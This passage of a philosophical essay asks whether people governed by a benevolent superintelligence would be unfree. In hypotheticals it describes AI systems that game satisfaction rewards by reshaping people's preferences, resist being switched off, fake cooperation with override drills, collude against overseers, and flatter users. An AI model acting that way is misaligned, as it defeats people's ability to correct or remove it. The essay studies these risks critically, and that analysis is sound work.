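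Some republicans doubt that a machine can dominate anyone. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms have no will of their own, so government by algorithm could involve less domination than government by moody and biased officials. Even for a program that scores loan applications, Sparks and Jayaram want citizens to have influence over the bank's officials, since the program might just transmit its creators' will. Their argument is plausible for such a program, but much less so for a system that makes plans and could defend its position against people who wanted to remove it.

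Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to their owners. But the test works only if people have an accurate sense of their own status. Contented subjects might feel no urge to flatter the machine, and so would seem to pass the test despite being completely in its power.

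### Whether it would be bad to be unfree

Luck replies by applying the same argument to God, whom he defines minimally as a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly machine. Nobody could overthrow God either, and Sparrow has said that benevolence is not enough, so God's goodness would not help. Anyone who would be glad if God existed must therefore reject one of the premises.

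Luck rejects the first. He thinks people should want *optimal* freedom, the most freedom they can have under a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so. He imagines a future in which humanity becomes decadent and fearful and sets out to destroy every alien civilization that might become a rival. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, while one that could act against them would stop it. Luck thinks the future in which it intervenes is clearly better. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

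A republican could accept that people would be unfree under God. The alien example concerns people who are about to harm others. It supports having someone who can stop a massacre, but not someone who manages people's housing, work and friendships for their own good. Gheaus's example does concern people's own good, but Luck concedes that the vulnerability that may justify dominating children does not extend to adults.

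Luck and Sparrow agree that people ruled by a friendly superintelligence would be less free, but they disagree about how much that matters. Luck says that losing some freedom might not be bad if the ruler is of the right kind, though he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be that kind of ruler.

### Keeping the power to take control back

Sparrow's conclusion would not follow if people could really remove the machine. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an arrangement meant to make that possible. Under this arrangement, a superintelligence governs only one specified area, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions keep authority over everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job.

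He argues that the right to override the system is worth little if people cannot use it in practice. Legislators can supervise a central bank even though they know less about money than the bankers, because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor with the help of their own economists, and appoint someone else. Each of these checks depends on legislators being able to judge the bank's performance. If the system is far more capable than its supervisors, they may not be able to tell good performance from bad, in which case the checks would all fail together.

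Three checks that each miss three abuses in ten will all miss the same abuse about 3 percent of the time if they work independently (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If they all rely on the same ability to understand what the system is doing, and that ability fails three times in ten, the figure rises to 30 percent.

Power can also shift to an AI system without anyone seizing it. A legislature that sees the system do well in one area may sensibly give it control of another, and then another. Voters may approve every step and still end up with a ruler they would not have chosen in a single decision.

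Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by using standards from democratic theory. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that failures can reveal limits in the theory as well as in the proposal. The second answer is better, because Pettit never had to explain how people could control an agent whose reasoning they cannot follow, and Rost thinks nobody yet has a good account of this. Several systems that checked each other might help, though people would have to trust that the systems were not colluding against them.

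People who can't evaluate a superintelligence's economic policy still know whether they are happy, so they might judge its performance by their own contentment. However, Rost points out that such a system could anticipate and influence whatever measures people judge it by, which would include contentment. Contented people also have little reason to test their override. If nobody has tried to use it for thirty years, neither they nor an outside observer may know whether it still works.

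### Four satisfied cities

The cities below are invented. Each has a million residents and an AI system that runs its housing, hospitals and budget. In each, 95 percent of residents truthfully say they are satisfied.

- **Delegation:** Residents voted to hand these jobs over. They vote again every five years, and enough of them still know how to run a hospital to take the work back.
- **Drift:** Residents voted in the same way, but the system offers comfort and entertainment and has no use for human managers. The managers have retired and people no longer want such jobs. Nobody planned this.
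- **Shaping:** The system gets its rewards from satisfaction scores, and it has found that lowering people's expectations of housing is cheaper than building houses. People cannot switch it off.
- **Inheritance:** The residents are grandchildren of people like those in the drift city, and have never known any other government.

The table applies each position to the four cities. The entries are applications of these views, not statements by the people who hold them.

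| | Delegation | Drift | Shaping | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Acceptable while people stay active in public life | Comfort has made people passive | Much like the training of wives | They have tried only one life |
| Elster | Their wants are probably autonomous | Adapted, unless they changed their minds through learning | Manipulated | Their history cannot show what they gave up |
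| Sen and Nussbaum | Good if capabilities are secure | Ignore the survey and look at capabilities | The same | The same |
| Khader | Not adaptive | Adaptive only if basic flourishing includes a say in government | Depends on what the system makes them want | Would they change their minds if they had a real chance to govern? |
| A sceptic like Baber | Believe them | Believe them, but offer the jobs | Wrong if people preferred not to be shaped | Believe them, since everyone inherits tastes |
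| A republican | Free, if they really can take control back | Unfree once they cannot | Unfree | Unfree |
| A consent theorist | Those who agreed have consented | They consented to less than they got | No consent, unless they asked for it | They have not consented |

Everyone judges delegation most favorably, though if 60 percent voted for the system, the other 40 percent never agreed to it, like the losing side in any election. The city could keep its powers usable by running its hospitals without the system for a month every year. That would show that residents still had the skills, but not that the system would step aside in a real dispute, because a system able to resist could also cooperate with every rehearsal.

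In the drift city, Elster's most direct test would be to offer residents seats on a hospital board. If they accept eagerly, their earlier contentment was adaptive. If nobody comes, they may have lost the habit of wanting power, or they may find board meetings dull. The residents would do well on most of Nussbaum's list, since they are healthy, safe and educated, but they have lost control over their surroundings and perhaps some practice in planning their own lives, much like the comfortable Victorian wife. Mill would say that they have the good despot he warned against, and that their satisfaction is one of the effects he predicted. A sceptic might answer that most people gave up growing their own food without losing much, and that giving up budgeting for hospitals may be no different, but I don't think that is quite right.

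 A shopper who no longer grows food can still change shops, whereas these residents have no other government to turn to.

Judging people by their capabilities gives the least guidance in the shaping city. Suppose its system also made everyone love reading and exercise. Residents would then do better on Sen's and Nussbaum's measures, and Khader would not call their new tastes adaptive, since they don't conflict with flourishing. Nussbaum could still object that the system had bypassed people's practical reason. Elster would object to the love of reading as much as to the lowered hopes for housing, because he cares about how people came to have their wants. People could also ask for such help, as a smoker might ask the system to make him want cigarettes less, but they would have consented only to the change they requested.

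The inheritance city raises the symmetry problem again, since people who grow up in democracies also learn to like what they have. Comparing approval rates under each way of life might break the symmetry, but this would be impossible if one system governed every city. That is a practical reason to leave some places outside its control. A consent theorist would object that the grandparents' vote cannot bind their grandchildren, but the same objection applies to most human governments, since hardly anyone alive voted for their country's constitution.

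### Resignation by design

Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects resigned to their situation. That doubt is weaker for an AI system that can measure what people want and test ways of changing it.

Suppose the system in the shaping city sends out two versions of a letter about the housing queue, each to 100,000 people. Afterwards, 70.0 percent of the first group and 70.6 percent of the second are satisfied with their housing. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 300, so this is fairly strong evidence that the second letter works better. A king who tried two speeches on 100 courtiers each could not detect such a small effect. If the system found forty improvements of this size and their effects added up, satisfaction would rise from 70 to 94 percent even if no new houses were built.

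Nobody would have to intend this. If engineers reward the system for high scores, it will tend to repeat whatever raises them. The reward supplies the kind of feedback that Mongin looked for in such explanations. Elster's doubt still partly applies, because people might react badly if they learned what the letters were for. Publishing the system's experiments would therefore be a useful safeguard if people could understand them.

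### Preference shaping as an alignment problem

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. A common approach is to infer people's preferences from their choices or ratings and train a system to satisfy them. Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences do not adequately represent human values. They proposed aligning each system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected. For a system that governs, one such standard might forbid it to use its office to improve people's opinion of it.

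Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a system judged only by how well it satisfies preferences could do equally well by respecting people or by changing what they want. They therefore treat people's preferences as part of what the system acts on. In their notation, *x* is the state of the world, *θ* a person's preferences, *b* her beliefs, *a* the system's action and *m* the way it presents information and options. The next state depends on all of these:

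(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

In the usual approach *θ* is fixed, so the system can do better only by changing the world. Here it can also do better by changing *θ*. Kanwal and Tran accept that all technology influences preferences to some extent, and propose five constraints on how a system may do so:

1. It should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper commitments.
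2. People should still endorse the course their lives took when they look back on it.
3. Their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
4. It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
5. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The third constraint would limit slow drift. If people's wish to govern themselves would have stayed at 8 out of 10 without the system, but falls by 0.1 a year with it, a limit of one point would stop the drift after ten years. But someone has to estimate what people would have wanted without the system. That estimate is hard to make for the first generation and close to meaningless for their grandchildren, who would have grown up in a different society.

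Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination or other structural harm. A system that left a Victorian wife's wants unchanged would preserve her meekness. The second constraint has a familiar weakness, since people judge their lives by the preferences they have at the end, which the system may have shaped. The fourth and fifth constraints seem more useful against a benevolent ruler, because they limit what it may do to people's knowledge and options even if it has already won their approval.

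Economists face a similar problem. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, which makes people's choices weaker evidence of their welfare. Ruan would measure lasting capabilities instead, much as Sen would.

### What present users like

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs that an AI assistant was distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They automatically classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) showed severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships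 and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. The method partly explains these low ratings, because the researchers often identified such cases by users' expressions of regret. Still, the ratings fit the worry that people complain about harm when they notice it and may otherwise be pleased with the conversation that caused it.

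Training on ratings does not necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of such replies.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on *sycophancy*, AI systems' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot, which had instructions to treat some participants' behaviour as justified and others' as unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality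 and said they were more likely to use it again. Participants called the two versions objective or fair about equally often.

One chatbot took the user's side and the other opposed the user, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. It also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologized.

Both studies support the claim that people can like an AI system's answers more when those answers are worse for their judgment, but neither is evidence about a governed population. The users chose to talk to a chatbot and could close the window, ask a friend or try a competitor. The chatbot did not control their homes or incomes, and they were rating only a conversation. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, and the chats in Cheng and colleagues' experiment lasted eight rounds, so neither study could show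 what happens to people's wants over decades.

### The case for accepting such a ruler

The best argument for benevolent AI rule is that it might produce good results. If an AI system ran hospitals so well that 10,000 fewer people died each year, anyone who wanted to keep human managers for the sake of freedom would have to justify the additional deaths to the patients' families. Rost also considers this the strongest argument, although he doubts that people could verify the results for themselves.

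Many people are already dominated by violent husbands, corrupt officials or dictators, and a benevolent system might protect them from all of these. A woman whose husband beats her could reasonably prefer a distant ruler who never interferes with her, even if she would be dominated either way. Luck notes that Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he describes. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets.

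This is a strong case for letting AI systems do a great deal, but a weaker one for making the arrangement irreversible. People could have the better hospitals and keep the power to dismiss the system. Voters might use that power to dismiss a good system by mistake, and some patients would die as a result. Someone who thinks this risk justifies removing the power has to be very sure that the system is good and will stay good, and the satisfaction of the people it governs is poor evidence of either.

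### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about handing control to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

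Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

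Amodei replied the same day. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security, just as they should not accept an autocrat because he decides faster. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

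"Free will" is a confusing name for what is at stake, because people who knowingly hand over a decision are using their will and may have consented. They become unfree, in the republican sense, if they can't take the decision back. Amodei's stated position on that question is close to his rivals', and none of them publicly defended rule by AI in this exchange.

Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. This distinction explains how someone can favour far more automation and still reject AI government, but it is harder to apply to a system that does many tasks. Designing a cancer drug is a task, but deciding which patients get it first is partly a political decision, and a system that schedules a hospital's treatments may make such decisions every day. As Rost's argument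 about gradual delegation suggests, a legislature could hand over a long series of such tasks and find that it had handed over much of the government. Patients might be equally satisfied before and after, so to find out whether AI was governing them, voters would have to check what the system could decide without anyone's permission.
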